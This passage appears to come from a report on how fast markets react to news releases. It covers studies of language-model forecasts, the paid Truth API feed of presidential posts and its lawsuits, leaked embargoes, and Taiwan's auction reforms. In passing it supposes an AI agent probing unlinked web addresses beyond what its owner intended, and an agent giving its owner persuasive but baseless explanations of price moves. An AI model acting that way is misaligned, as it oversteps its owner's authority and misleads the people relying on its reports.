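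Scholtus and colleagues also examined the order book in the minute after the news. When algorithms were more active, there was more trading and more shares were on offer at the best prices, but volatility was higher and fewer shares were on offer in the book as a whole. Small orders could therefore trade easily, but large ones moved the price further. Whether the bid-ask spread narrowed or widened depended on how they measured algorithmic trading, so their results do not clearly show whether it helped overall.

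Chordia and colleagues, whose work on the speed of the price response came up earlier, also measured the profits. They added up what all participants together earned by trading in the direction of the surprise. The average was $19,000 per release in the fund and about $50,000 in the futures, before commissions and the cost of data feeds, and it fell every year:

| Year | Fund, profit per release | Futures, profit per release |
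|---|---|---|
| 2011 (futures from July) | $38,000 | $165,000 |
| 2012 | $24,000 | $62,000 |
| 2013 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| 2014 | none | $9,000 |

The sums are small because few quotes stay stale for long. Trading became about ten times as intense in the first quarter of a second after a release, but market makers were changing their quotes at the same time. Profits were lower after releases that set off more quote changes. Over the years, market makers also offered fewer shares at the best prices, and trades became less useful for predicting the price. Prices increasingly moved because market makers read the released number and updated their quotes without first losing money to someone who had read it.

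Chordia and colleagues attribute the decline in profits to competition and warn that rules against fast trading could do more harm than good. Competition fits the evidence on quotes, but 2011 was also unusually turbulent, and calmer markets afterward would have reduced profits even without more competition. Low profits alone don't refute the case for batch auctions, because firms in the sniping model spend all their trading gains on equipment.

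A rough calculation suggests that economic releases account for a small part of what fast traders earn in shares. If they earn $50,000 in S&P 500 futures on each of 250 releases a year, the total is $12.5 million. Budish and colleagues estimated that a single arbitrage, between those futures in Chicago and the matching fund in New York, was worth about $75 million a year. The comparison leaves out interest-rate futures and currencies, which respond strongly to the same news.

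### Earnings reports outside regular hours

Like official releases, company earnings reports come out at a time that traders know in advance and combine headline figures with pages of text. The great majority of US companies publish them before the regular session opens at 9:30 a.m. or after it ends at 4 p.m., when fewer people trade.

Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, examined nearly 8 billion after-hours trades in 50 heavily traded US stocks between 2008 and 2020. They tested for jumps, meaning price changes that happen in one step rather than many small ones. A stock jumped in more than 90% of the after-hours sessions in which its company reported earnings, compared with under 4% of the others. Other companies' shares often jumped too. A heavily traded stock in the same industry was more than twice as likely to jump as a thinly traded one in another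 industry.

The researchers then tested a simple strategy of buying after good surprises, selling after bad ones and closing the position at 6:30 p.m. Trading at the midpoint between bid and offer would have earned an average of 1.50% per announcement. Traders cannot count on getting that price, and at the prices actually on offer the return was 0.72%. Waiting five seconds reduced it to 0.41%, and with longer delays it was indistinguishable from zero.

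Those averages combine two different periods. Between 2008 and 2015, a trader who waited ten seconds, long enough for a person to read the headline figure and trade, still earned 0.80% per announcement. From 2016 to 2020, even trading immediately did not reliably make money after the cost of crossing the bid-ask spread.

The result applies to 50 of the easiest stocks to trade. Grégoire and Martineau (2022) studied a broader group of companies and concluded that after-hours spreads were too wide for anyone to profit, even someone who knew in advance where the price would settle. So for smaller companies, the absence of profits does not necessarily mean that the price was right.

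### A fast reaction with a long aftermath

Dutta (2026), in *Exact Phase-Type Point Processes for Certified Measurement and Prediction of Event Streams*, asked how much of the activity after a release is a response to the news and how much is the market responding to itself. The data cover six markets around 670 scheduled economic releases between 2022 and 2026. The analysis uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The expected rate of events, such as price moves, is a sum of four parts:

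rate = usual activity + effect of earlier moves + effect of the release + build-up before the release

The second part can greatly prolong a short shock. Suppose each move sets off 0.8 further moves on average. One move caused directly by the news then results in 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 moves in total, including itself, spread over time. If each move set off one or more others on average, the activity would never die down.

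For consumer prices, payrolls, producer prices and the Federal Reserve's policy statement, the market absorbed the direct effect in about a second. The full response, including the echoes, was half complete after 16 to 137 seconds and 90% complete after 5 to 11 minutes. Dutta also fitted the model to matched periods without news to check that it did not detect false reactions.

The long aftermath is consistent with the finding that prices adjust within seconds, because prices can keep moving up and down around a new level for minutes without offering a predictable profit. The aftermath also means that an AI agent that needs ten or twenty seconds to read a statement will start trading while other programs are still reacting to one another. The model does not identify why any particular trader acted, so it may count some late reactions to the news itself as reactions to other trades.

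### Did language models speed up the reaction to Fed minutes?

The minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings, released three weeks after each meeting, are long and have no headline number, so reacting to them requires reading the text. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that since 2017 the move in US share prices 15 seconds after the minutes came out had begun to match the move after 15 minutes. No person can read the minutes in 15 seconds, so the IMF took the change as a possible sign that traders were using AI.

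The match is partly arithmetical, because the first 15 seconds are included in the 15 minutes. If price changes before and after the 15-second mark are unrelated, the correlation between the early move and the whole move is

√(share of the total variance that comes from the first 15 seconds)

An early share of one tenth gives a correlation of 0.32, and a share of one half gives 0.71. Faster trading therefore raises the correlation even if later price changes are pure noise. However, the finding suggests that the early moves did not usually reverse. If programs had been badly misreading the minutes, later traders would have pushed prices back.

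The date is weak evidence that language models were responsible. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's models, in 2017, but they built it for translation. Models that could reliably interpret a long policy document came years later, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Simpler programs could already count key words or compare the minutes with the previous edition. If language models were responsible, one would expect gradual improvement with a marked step in the 2020s.

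Prices also began reacting faster to news that traders could use without reading prose. In an earlier study of 2008 and 2009, roughly half of the ten-second reaction to economic figures came in the first two seconds, compared with about four-fifths in the sample of Chordia and colleagues. Christensen and colleagues found a change in earnings reactions around 2016, and the strategy they tested used only the headline surprise. Better data feeds, faster connections and more competition could have produced the same pattern for Fed minutes.

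The Fed publishes only eight sets of minutes a year, so the IMF had about sixty releases to work with after 2017, and a few large moves could sway the result. Later estimates do not settle the matter. Dutta found an even faster reaction, one second, to the Fed's policy statement, but the statement contains the interest-rate decision, which a fixed program can find without understanding the rest. So far, the IMF's finding is reasonable evidence that machines now drive the first response to long documents, but poor evidence that those machines use language models. A convincing test would compare minutes with purely numerical releases over the same years, or identify which firms traded in the first 15 seconds and what software they used.

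### Can anyone trade on a language model's reading?

Researchers can also give news to language models and check whether the models' readings predict prices. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) provide background on timing in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*. They used AI to classify 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026. From five days before publication to the close of publication day, the average stock moved 0.58% in the direction of the news. Twenty trading days later, that move had shrunk to 0.20%.

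Part of that reversal was unrelated to the news, because stocks with neutral coverage also drifted down against the benchmark. After correcting for this, Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices kept moving for weeks in the direction of numerical news, such as earnings, while the initial reaction to softer stories, such as product launches, reversed. Some price moves that appear to anticipate news are moves that journalists wrote about afterwards, and daily closing prices cannot distinguish these from real anticipation.

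Several of the same researchers then ran a stricter test in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026). They gave models the news about S&P 500 companies available at 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before the market opened. The models answered fixed questions with probabilities rather than text. One such question was how far a stock would rise or fall relative to the market and its sector over the next five days. The researchers compared three commercial models with one they had trained on earlier news and returns.

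Tests on old data can easily make a model look better than it is. The model may have learned during training what happened next, or the researchers may have tried many versions and reported the best. Dehkordi and colleagues removed company names, people, dates and price moves from the news. They chose their methods using data from 2025, recorded a digital fingerprint of the analysis plan, and only then unlocked the results for January to July 2026. The test covered 13,748 cases on 140 trading days.

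They also split each day's return at the open. Suppose a stock closes at $100, opens the next morning at $103 after good news, and closes at $103.50. A close-to-close test would show a 3.5% gain for the model, but someone who read the news before the open and bought at the opening price would have earned about 0.5%.

The main measure was the rank correlation between the model's forecasts and companies' actual price moves, adjusted for the market and the sector. The researchers calculated it each day and averaged the results across days. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the three commercial models, the correlation was 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight move and −0.001 to 0.002 with the move from the open to the close.

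An overnight correlation of 0.075 is low but not trivial. For one of the commercial models, the fifth of companies with the most favorable forecasts outperformed the fifth with the least favorable by 0.81 of a typical daily move. By the open, however, prices already reflected everything the models had found in the news.

The model the researchers trained themselves did worse. The correlation between its forecasts and the whole day's move fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in the blinded test, too low to distinguish reliably from zero. They later looked for conditions under which the forecasts worked after the open. Eight of 75 combinations of model and condition looked promising in both validation quarters, but five of those eight predicted the wrong direction in 2026. Developers who sell trading agents based on past simulated returns face the same problem.

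None of the planned strategies survived trading costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried. The simplest one bought and sold at the open and closed its positions at the end of the day. With the researchers' own model, it broke even at a cost of only 0.5 basis points per trade, while the lowest cost they considered was 5 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026) had earlier found that ChatGPT's reading of headlines could predict a small price drift after the open, but their strategy also became unprofitable when a purchase and sale together cost 20 basis points.

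The commercial models could often identify the companies even with the names hidden. Asked to choose among four similar firms, they picked the right one in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each firm usually had. The models came out in October 2026, after the test period, so their training data may include some of the news. However, memory of later prices probably does not explain the main result, because it should also have helped with the move after the open. An openly available model that rarely recognised the companies showed the same split at a smaller scale. The researchers plan a further test on news published after the models' release.

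The models were no better at judging whether the market had reacted too much or too little. When one of them classed a reaction as too small, the price did not move further in the same direction over the next twenty days. The same model could explain 15.8% of the variation in a stock's own daily moves when it was shown the price move, but only 0.8% from the day's news alone. An agent could easily give its owner a persuasive explanation of a price change it could not have forecast.

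### Who still profits from reading the news

The blinded test does not rule out profits for traders who act before the open. US shares trade from 4 a.m., and by 9:15 part of the overnight move had already happened. Dehkordi and colleagues did not separate the price change before their models read the news from the change after it. One of their comparisons suggests that the model they examined agreed best with the market when the news was fresh and other traders were responding to it too. The overnight correlation was 0.115 when the latest article had appeared after 8 a.m., 0.061 when it had appeared between 4 and 8 a.m., and not significant when it was older.

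Any remaining profit from trading on news about large US companies therefore probably goes to firms that read the news as it arrives and can trade outside regular hours. These firms also need to trade cheaply, since wide spreads can cancel the whole gain, as they did after earnings announcements. A private investor whose agent reads the morning's news and buys when the stock market opens at 9:30 is too late. When an inflation report comes out at 8:30, for example, traders in index futures have an hour to respond before the open.

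Smaller companies may be different. Fewer traders follow them, and Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices kept drifting after numerical news across a much wider set of stocks. Unscheduled official documents may also be different. The blinded test covered company news and measured prices at the open, at 10 a.m. and at the close, so it did not cover the first minute after a court ruling or a president's post, when a language model would have its best chance of reacting before other traders.

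## Unequal access to official releases

An AI agent can trade early on a president's post only if its owner receives the post in time. Since August 2026, Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns the social network Truth Social, has sold financial firms a faster, direct feed of posts by President Trump and other officials. This is a tiered release, which gives some recipients the same information earlier or faster than others.

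A university sold a tiered release for years, and government agencies have created others by accident. These cases give some idea of how much a head start is worth and how much of it a publisher can remove.

### A paid feed of a president's posts

Trump Media announced the feed, Truth API, on 16 July 2026 and launched it on 1 August (Hoyt, 2026, *Trump can't be made to hand over records*). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program pass data to another. In the launch statement, which Reuters reported, the company said the feed was intended for firms that lose most when information reaches them late, such as algorithmic traders.

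The feed carries the platform's ten most popular accounts. They include the accounts of Trump, the White House, the vice president, the press secretary and two cabinet members, according to The Intercept and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a federal lawsuit over the service. The complaint gives the price as $100,000 a month, or $60,000 for customers who commit to three years.

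At least five clients had signed up by the launch, according to Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026). Kevin McGurn, the company's interim chief executive, told investors on 10 August that there were more than ten. Two weeks later he put the number in the "mid-teens", according to Political Wire's *Trump Media CEO Defends Faster Access to Trump’s Posts* (2026). The company described its customers as "primarily high-frequency trading firms" without naming them, according to NPR's *Trump sued over service selling faster access to Truth Social posts*. In October, Reuters identified three of them as the trading firms Susquehanna and Jump Trading and the data and news company Bloomberg. trend.at's *Truth API & Kryptogeschäfte verhelfen Trump Media zu Gewinn* (2026) repeats those names.

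The results suggest fewer paying customers than McGurn's count. *The Only Thing Driving Truth Social's Revenue* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Truth API brought in $1.3 million of the quarter's $3 million in revenue. The service ran for two months of that quarter, so it earned about $650,000 a month. That equals six or seven customers paying $100,000 a month, or about eleven paying $60,000. The actual number could be higher if some firms started late or negotiated a discount.

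Trump has a personal interest in these sales because a trust of which he is the sole beneficiary owns about 41% of Trump Media, a stake worth more than $1 billion when the complaint was filed in August. He has also agreed with the company to post on Truth Social first and wait six hours before repeating a post elsewhere. The agreement allows exceptions for posts about government and politics, but he has seldom used them. From 1 January to 8 August 2026 he published more than 4,000 posts on Truth Social, 160 on his Meta account and 18 on X. Traders who want his announcements promptly therefore have to get them from Truth Social.

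### Faster delivery and advance access

Critics and some headlines call the service "early access", which could mean either advance access or faster delivery. A subscriber with advance access receives a post before it is published. With faster delivery, the post is published to everyone at the same moment but reaches the subscriber sooner.

Trump Media says it sells only faster delivery. In the Financial Times' *Kevin McGurn, the executive turning Trump’s posts into a media empire* (2026), McGurn said that everything happens in real time and that machines will always be quicker than people. The complaint uses the phrase "advance access" in its first sentence, but it later describes in detail a feed that delivers posts faster than the public gets them. Novaknown's *Trump’s Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026) also describes the service as faster delivery.

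The way a release is delivered can give some traders a useful head start. A direct feed can send a post to subscribers immediately. Trading firms that do not subscribe can use a scraper, a program that repeatedly loads the public page and copies anything new. A scraper that checks ten times a second finds a post 50 milliseconds after publication on average. Someone waiting for a phone notification learns of it much later.

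Trump Media also controls the slower route. McGurn promised "a lot of friction for those folks that aren't coming to us directly", meaning scrapers. The company can therefore make its paid feed more valuable by slowing the alternatives, even if the feed itself gets no faster. Exchanges that sell fast connections have a similar interest in keeping speed valuable, but they do not write the news that traders race to act on.

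For an AI agent, the size of the gap matters a great deal. Suppose one firm's language model needs 400 milliseconds to interpret a post and a rival's needs 600. If only the rival subscribes to the feed, and this saves it 50 milliseconds, the firm with the quicker model still wins by 150 milliseconds. If obstacles to scraping raise that firm's delay to two seconds, the subscriber wins despite its slower model. Programs that look only for a company's name need almost no reading time, so even a 50-millisecond advantage would decide races between them.

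AI companies may become customers too. McGurn said in August that Trump Media was discussing access with news organisations and AI companies (Sunil, 2026, *Trump Media says Wall Street are paying up to $100K*). If a large model provider passed the feed on to its users, their agents would all receive each post at the same time, and sooner than people following the public page.

### The company's defence and the critics' case

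McGurn also argues that "literally everyone does it". Many social networks and news organisations sell data feeds, and the company made the same point in its response to the federal suit, which the Free Speech Center carried. McGurn told the Financial Times that AI companies were already scraping the site and profiting from its posts, and said he saw no difference. His argument has some merit, since a licensed feed open to any firm that pays is at least more visible than a private contest between scrapers, and a news agency's scoop can move prices as much as a minor presidential post.

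The critics reply that a president's announcements are not a company's product. Renée Jones, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) division that oversees company disclosure, told Fortune (2026) that material nonpublic information belongs to the government or the American people. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee objected in a letter to the SEC that a class of traders could buy a head start on information of national consequence. The comparison with news agencies is also weak here, because an agency pays reporters to find its scoops, while taxpayers fund the presidency.

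Some critics call the service insider trading. The American Bazaar's *Truth API draws criticism* (2026) quotes the financial journalist James Surowiecki, who argues that Trump is selling information that belongs to his employer, the government, and that subscribers knowingly buy misappropriated information. This theory requires the information to be nonpublic when the subscriber trades, so it could depend on whether subscribers receive posts before publication or only receive published posts faster.

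American law does not always treat news as public as soon as it is announced. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court ruled against a company director who ordered shares just after a press conference about a mineral discovery, before the news had gone out on the main financial wire. The court held that insiders must wait until the news is effectively available to investors. But the director was an insider of the company whose shares he bought, unlike a trading firm that subscribes to a feed. The case also concerned a delay of minutes, and it is uncertain how a court would apply the ruling to milliseconds. The SEC had brought no enforcement action by late September, according to Novaknown.

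### The lawsuits

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued Trump Media in the city's Superior Court on 21 September 2026. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and asks the court to ban Truth API and any similar service and award damages, according to KQED's *San Francisco Sues Trump to Stop Early Access*. Chiu says the company "created a marketplace that enables insider trading". Press coverage up to early December had not reported a ruling.

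In the federal case, The Intercept, a news organisation, and Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit, sued Trump, two of his aides and two White House bodies on 12 August. They argue that the First Amendment guarantees equal access to a president's public announcements, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids unreasonable charges for a government benefit. Neither claim requires proof that anyone traded illegally. On 31 August they asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continued (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2026).

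In November the Justice Department asked Judge J. Paul Oetken to delay discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records, because he might dismiss some or all of the claims. On 24 November, Oetken allowed limited discovery. *Court Orders Trump Media to Hand Over Truth Social Records* (Washington, 2026), The Intercept's article about its own case, reports that the plaintiffs can now request Trump Media's records on how the service operates and whether other media companies subscribe. Server records of when each post was sent to the feed and when it appeared on the website would show whether subscribers get advance access.

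### What a head start costs per release

The price of Truth API is some evidence of what buyers expect to gain. Trump posted about 550 times a month in the first part of 2026, so a firm paying $100,000 a month spends about $180 per post. Vu Vuković, a hedge fund partner quoted in The American Bazaar, called most of the posts "complete noise" and said that the market does not react 90% of the time. If that rough figure is right, the firm pays about $1,800 for each post that moves a price.

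A few large moves could pay for a subscription. Novaknown cites one from San Francisco's complaint. U.S. Steel's shares rose from $42.90 to $52.55 after Trump dropped his opposition to Nippon Steel's investment in the company in May 2025. A trader who bought about 10,400 shares at the old price and sold at the new one would have made $100,000. A fast trader would probably have made less in the first few milliseconds, because it could buy only the shares still on offer at stale prices. Vuković also warned that prices sometimes move in the opposite direction from what a trader would expect, so even the fastest firm can lose money.

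The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a survey of households published twice a month, is an older example of paid early access. Until July 2013, Thomson Reuters, which paid the university about $1.1 million a year for distribution rights, sent the index to clients of a high-speed feed at 9:54:58 a.m. and to its ordinary subscribers at 9:55:00, before the public release at 10:00. Press reports at the time said the high-speed feed cost about $6,000 a month.

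| Service | Fee per month | Releases per month | Fee per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth API, monthly contract | $100,000 | about 550 Trump posts | $180 |
| Same, if one post in ten moves prices | $100,000 | about 55 | $1,800 |
| Truth API, three-year contract, one post in ten | $60,000 | about 55 | $1,100 |
| Michigan survey, two-second head start | about $6,000 | 2 | $3,000 |

The fees per useful release are of a similar size. They are small compared with the combined profits of all traders in S&P 500 futures, which Chordia and colleagues estimated at roughly $50,000 per economic release, although those profits had fallen to $9,000 by 2014. A fee indicates only the minimum a subscriber hopes to gain, and firms may also pay because they fear being the only one without the feed.

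### Did the two seconds hurt ordinary traders?

Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second head start in July 2013 during an investigation by New York's attorney general, who considered it unfair to other investors. *Early Peek Advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examined how the head start had affected the market. It compared S&P 500 futures trading around releases before and after the arrangement suddenly ended, using records timed to fractions of a second.

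While the arrangement lasted, a burst of trading came just after 9:54:58, and most of the price adjustment was over within 200 milliseconds. Ordinary subscribers who received the number at 9:55:00 traded at prices that already reflected it. After the suspension, the burst moved to 9:55:00.

This supports the view that tiering may do ordinary traders little harm. A person who reads the figure at 9:55 and takes ten seconds to place an order trades at a price that has already adjusted, with or without the early feed. Without the feed, fast firms would still race at 9:55:00 and finish long before that person could act. The feed mainly affects which fast firms profit and whether they do so two seconds sooner.

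Market makers who do not subscribe have more reason to complain. In the earlier example with a $90 prize, a market maker as fast as its four rivals expects to lose $72. If the rivals get the number two seconds early and the market maker does not, it loses the full $90. It can protect itself by withdrawing its quotes just before 9:54:58, because it knows the release schedule. Ordinary investors who leave standing offers in the book face the same risk, and fewer of them follow the schedule.

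That protection does not exist for a president's post, so a market maker without Truth API has to charge a slightly wider spread all day or buy the feed. The Michigan findings also concern one of the world's most heavily traded futures contracts and a survey that seldom changed anyone's view of the economy much. Traders with early access to a post about a single company could trade against far more stale quotes if its shares are thinly traded. Hu, Pan and Wang's results are therefore good evidence that not every head start harms slow traders, but they are only weak evidence that Truth API is harmless.

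The university used the money from Thomson Reuters to help pay for its survey, and without a buyer there might have been less information for anyone. This argument for selling early access is weaker for a president's posts, which cost almost nothing to produce. He would presumably announce a tariff even if nobody paid a subscription fee.

### Embargoes that leaked

Agencies that do not sell early access may still provide it for free. For decades, many of them did so by admitting reporters to lock-ups. The risks of this practice became clear on 18 September 2013, when the Federal Reserve surprised most investors by deciding to continue its bond purchases at full pace.

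The Fed released its statement in Washington at 2:00 p.m. Nanex, a market data firm, found that gold futures near Chicago and shares in the New York area both reacted within about a millisecond of 2:00. Even light takes more than three milliseconds to travel from Washington to Chicago. Someone had probably already sent the decision to computers near the exchanges, which held it until 2:00. Traders could have profited from this without seeing the decision early, because it saved the travel time. The Fed's rules did not allow news organisations to send the statement out of the lock-up before 2:00, and it later questioned them about their procedures.

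Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can Information Be Locked Up?*, looked for trading on the news during the embargo. They measured order imbalance, the difference between buying and selling, in S&P 500 futures before Fed announcements from 1997 to 2013. While reporters had the decision under embargo, the imbalance tended to match the direction of the coming surprise, and it helped predict how the market would react. A rough estimate put the total profits from this trading between $14 million and $256 million.

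The study found no such pattern before the embargo began, which makes lucky forecasting a less likely explanation. It also found none during the lock-ups for payrolls, consumer prices and gross domestic product. This difference suggests that physical security works, since officials at the Labor Department controlled the reporters' communication lines. But the futures records do not identify the traders. The timing points towards people with embargoed access. It does not prove that a reporter leaked anything, because an official could have done so in the same minutes.

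Prices can also move early without a leak. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) found that prices began moving in the right direction about half an hour before seven of the 21 market-moving announcements it studied. On average, this drift made up about half of the total price adjustment. Leaks could cause it, but so could trading by firms that collect their own data on shopping, hiring or prices and forecast the figure better than the consensus does. AI agents that gather and analyse such data could add to this early trading, and rules about release times would not stop it.

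### Technical gaps

The SEC accidentally created a tiered release through EDGAR, the system that publishes US company filings. It sent filings to paying subscribers, mostly data companies, through one channel and posted them on its public website through another, which took a different amount of time.

*Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) compared when subscribers and the public website received filings that disclosed company insiders' purchases of their own firm's shares. Subscribers got the filing first in 57% of cases. Prices, trading volume and spreads began to respond about 30 seconds before the filing reached the public website. Even a language model could read a short form and place an order many times over in that time. The SEC said in late 2014 that it would change the system so that filings reached the website before they reached subscribers.

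The gap was even longer in Britain. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes the government's official fiscal forecast, which it is supposed to release after the finance minister finishes the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025, it uploaded the forecast to its website in advance. The site didn't link to it, but its web address followed the pattern of earlier reports, and faulty settings let anyone who guessed the address download it.

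According to the office's investigation, the first download came at 11:35 a.m., about an hour before the speech. The computer that downloaded the file had tried 32 times since early that morning. By the time staff removed the file shortly after noon, 32 internet addresses had downloaded it 43 times. Reuters began publishing the contents at 11:41, and British government bonds and the pound moved before the minister spoke. Someone had also opened the previous forecast early, in March. The head of the office, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week.

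For roughly six minutes, only people who had guessed the address could read the forecast. Reuters then published what it found, which made the information available to anyone who followed the news. A trading firm would have had no reason to share it. Guessing addresses is also easy to automate. An AI agent told to find a report as soon as it exists might work out the naming pattern from old links and try likely addresses all morning, even if its owner had not intended that. Leaving a page unlinked therefore does not protect a market-moving document, which should stay off public servers until the release time.

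### What publishers can do

Publishers have the most control over who sees a release early. In July 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers and officials its figures up to 24 hours before publication. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, in *Drift Begone!*, found that informed trading in the pound before British releases then fell markedly. The fall suggests that some of the earlier trading had relied on leaks rather than good forecasts. Because it followed a change in access, it is stronger evidence than a coincidence of timing in one set of trades.

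The US Department of Agriculture ended early press access to its crop reports in August 2018. It had kept reporters in a lock-up until noon, but they could then immediately send the figures over their own fast lines, while the department's website took a second or two to show the report. The department cited heavy trading in those seconds. The change removed that head start and left traders competing to download the page fastest.

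The Labor Department first planned only to bar computers and other electronic devices from its lock-up, a change it announced in January 2020 to take effect in March. Reporters could still have studied the figures and made notes for half an hour, so readers would still have benefited from prepared journalism, but reporters could not have loaded numbers into a feed for traders. The department instead closed the lock-up later that year, which left in place the differences in download speed that MNI measured.

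A publisher could reduce such differences with synchronised feeds, placing copies of the release in several data centres in advance and using accurate clocks to open them all at the official time. Traders in Aurora and Carteret would then receive the figure at the same moment, much as they did after the Fed's statement in 2013, but under the agency's control and on equal terms. But secret data would sit on more machines before the release, and the British forecast shows how easily one of them can be exposed.

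Encryption can limit that risk. An agency could distribute an encrypted copy of the document an hour early and publish a short key at the release time. *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a version of this. Readers would already have the report, however large, so a congested website would matter less. The key would still take longer to reach more distant readers, and anyone who obtained it early could read the full report.

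Publishing outside trading hours gives everyone time to read a release before trading, but the publisher does not control those hours. The Department of Agriculture used to release its main crop reports at 8:30 a.m., while the grain futures market was closed. In May 2012, CME Group extended grain trading to 21 hours a day, so the reports began to come out during trading. In January 2013, the department moved the releases to noon, when many traders would be active. Stock-index futures also now trade almost around the clock. An exchange could instead pause trading for a release, but that raises separate problems.

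An agency can also help small firms by publishing its figures in a fixed, documented, machine-readable format, so that they don't have to buy a vendor's feed or write software to find a number in a web page. Similarly, a central bank could mark every sentence that differs from its previous statement. This would save language models some work and reduce crude mistakes, but firms would still differ in how well they interpreted the changes. The marks would also help the fastest programs, which could act on the changes without a language model.

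For Truth Social posts, the simplest remedy is to publish the same text on a free government feed at the same time. Trump's agreement with the company would not prevent this, because it lets him waive the six-hour wait for posts about government. Subscribers might still get a better-organised feed, but they would lose most of the advantage of having the only fast source.

An open feed would need proof of authenticity, since false headlines can move prices too. To sign a release digitally, the publisher uses a secret key to produce a code that matches only that exact text. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key in well under a millisecond. An AI agent could refuse to trade on a supposed official release that lacks a valid signature. The signature cannot show that the statement is accurate, or that the person who posted it had permission. If an official's account signed posts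 automatically, anyone who took it over could sign a false announcement, so the publisher would need to keep the key separate from the account and require a second person to approve its use.

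## Exchanges that changed their timing rules

Even when a publisher gives everyone a release at the same time, the exchange's rules determine whose order trades first. A few exchanges have slowed trading, sped it up or grouped orders together, and researchers have compared the markets before and after. Exchanges rarely change one thing at a time, so the new timing rule may not explain all of the difference.

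### Taiwan's shorter auctions

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions all day instead of a continuous order book. After each auction it published the unfilled orders at the five best prices on each side. Between 2010 and 2014 it cut the interval between auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds to 5 seconds.

Twu and Wang (2017), in *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, compared the six months before and after each cut for 80 to 89 large companies. Each cut applied to every stock at once, so there was no comparison group, and they instead adjusted for overnight moves in each stock, the exchange rate and Taiwanese index futures, which traded continuously throughout. One of their measures, net price impact, divides a stock's price move over the day by the value traded. A lower number means investors can trade more without moving the price.

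| Cut in interval | Date | Auctions with a trade, before and after | Net price impact, before and after | Estimated effect on price impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 seconds | May 2010 | 80%, 74% | 6.77, 6.38 | +0.12 |
| 20 to 15 seconds | July 2013 | 73%, 63% | 6.02, 4.97 | −1.07 |
| 15 to 10 seconds | February 2014 | 64%, 54% | 4.48, 4.30 | not significant |
| 10 to 5 seconds | December 2014 | 52%, 37% | 5.40, 4.10 | −1.32 |

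Liquidity clearly improved after two of the four cuts. The number of daily trades more than doubled over the whole period, but the average trade shrank from about 70,000 shares to 26,000. This fits Du and Zhu's prediction that traders split their orders when auctions are more frequent.

Prices did not become more efficient overall. The five-second interval did best on a combined score that weighted efficiency, liquidity and stability equally. The 25-second interval did best on efficiency alone, and the ten-second interval on stability alone. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight a regulator gives each criterion.

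Twu and Wang also put Taiwanese data into two of the formulas for the best interval. Du and Zhu's formula gave less than a tenth of a second, and Fricke and Gerig's gave one to three seconds. Twu and Wang preferred about two seconds, partly because they feared that a much shorter interval would start a speed race.

Their sample contained only large companies. Chan and Huang, in *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality: Active versus Inactive Stocks*, studied the cuts from 2013 on and found different effects in actively traded and inactive stocks. In active stocks, the order book became deeper and prices steadier, but volume fell. In inactive stocks, trading increased and spreads narrowed, but the order book became thinner and prices less efficient.

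Tseng (2024), in *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume*, examined 120 large and 120 small companies for 15 days before and after two of the cuts in the auction interval. Institutions priced their orders more aggressively when auctions came faster, while individuals became more cautious in large stocks. Fifteen days is a short time to judge lasting habits, but the difference is plausible, since a person watching a screen can do little more with an auction every five seconds than with one every ten.

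### The switch to continuous trading

On 23 March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced its auctions with a continuous order book, except at the open and the close. It had been preparing the change for about a decade, but the switch came during the pandemic sell-off. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that day that Taiwanese shares had lost $340 billion in two weeks and that some traders worried any technical problem would add to the turmoil.

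Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, controlled for the pandemic in two ways. They matched Taiwan's 100 largest companies with Korean companies of similar size, volume and volatility, because South Korea had a similar outbreak and public health response. They also compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst months.

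They split the effective spread into price impact and realized spread. Price impact is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, and it rises when snipers take stale quotes. The realized spread is the rest, which covers the market maker's other costs and profit.

| Basis points of the share price | Auctions | Continuous book | Estimated effect of the switch |
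|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36% |
| Realized spread | 17.73 | 15.07 | −11% |
| Effective spread (the sum) | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5% |

The estimates control for what happened in Korea and for changes in volume, volatility and trade size. The rise in price impact matches the sniping model's prediction. Market makers recovered part of the resulting loss elsewhere, perhaps because they could now adjust their holdings at any time instead of every five seconds. For an investor who buys and later sells NT$1 million of shares, the 5% increase comes to about NT$110, compared with a transaction tax of NT$3,000 on the sale.

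Trading volume rose by about 6%. Indriawan and colleagues attribute the increase to sniping, which creates trades, and note that exchanges earn fees on volume even when investors' costs go up. Of their four main measures of price efficiency, one improved and three did not change significantly.

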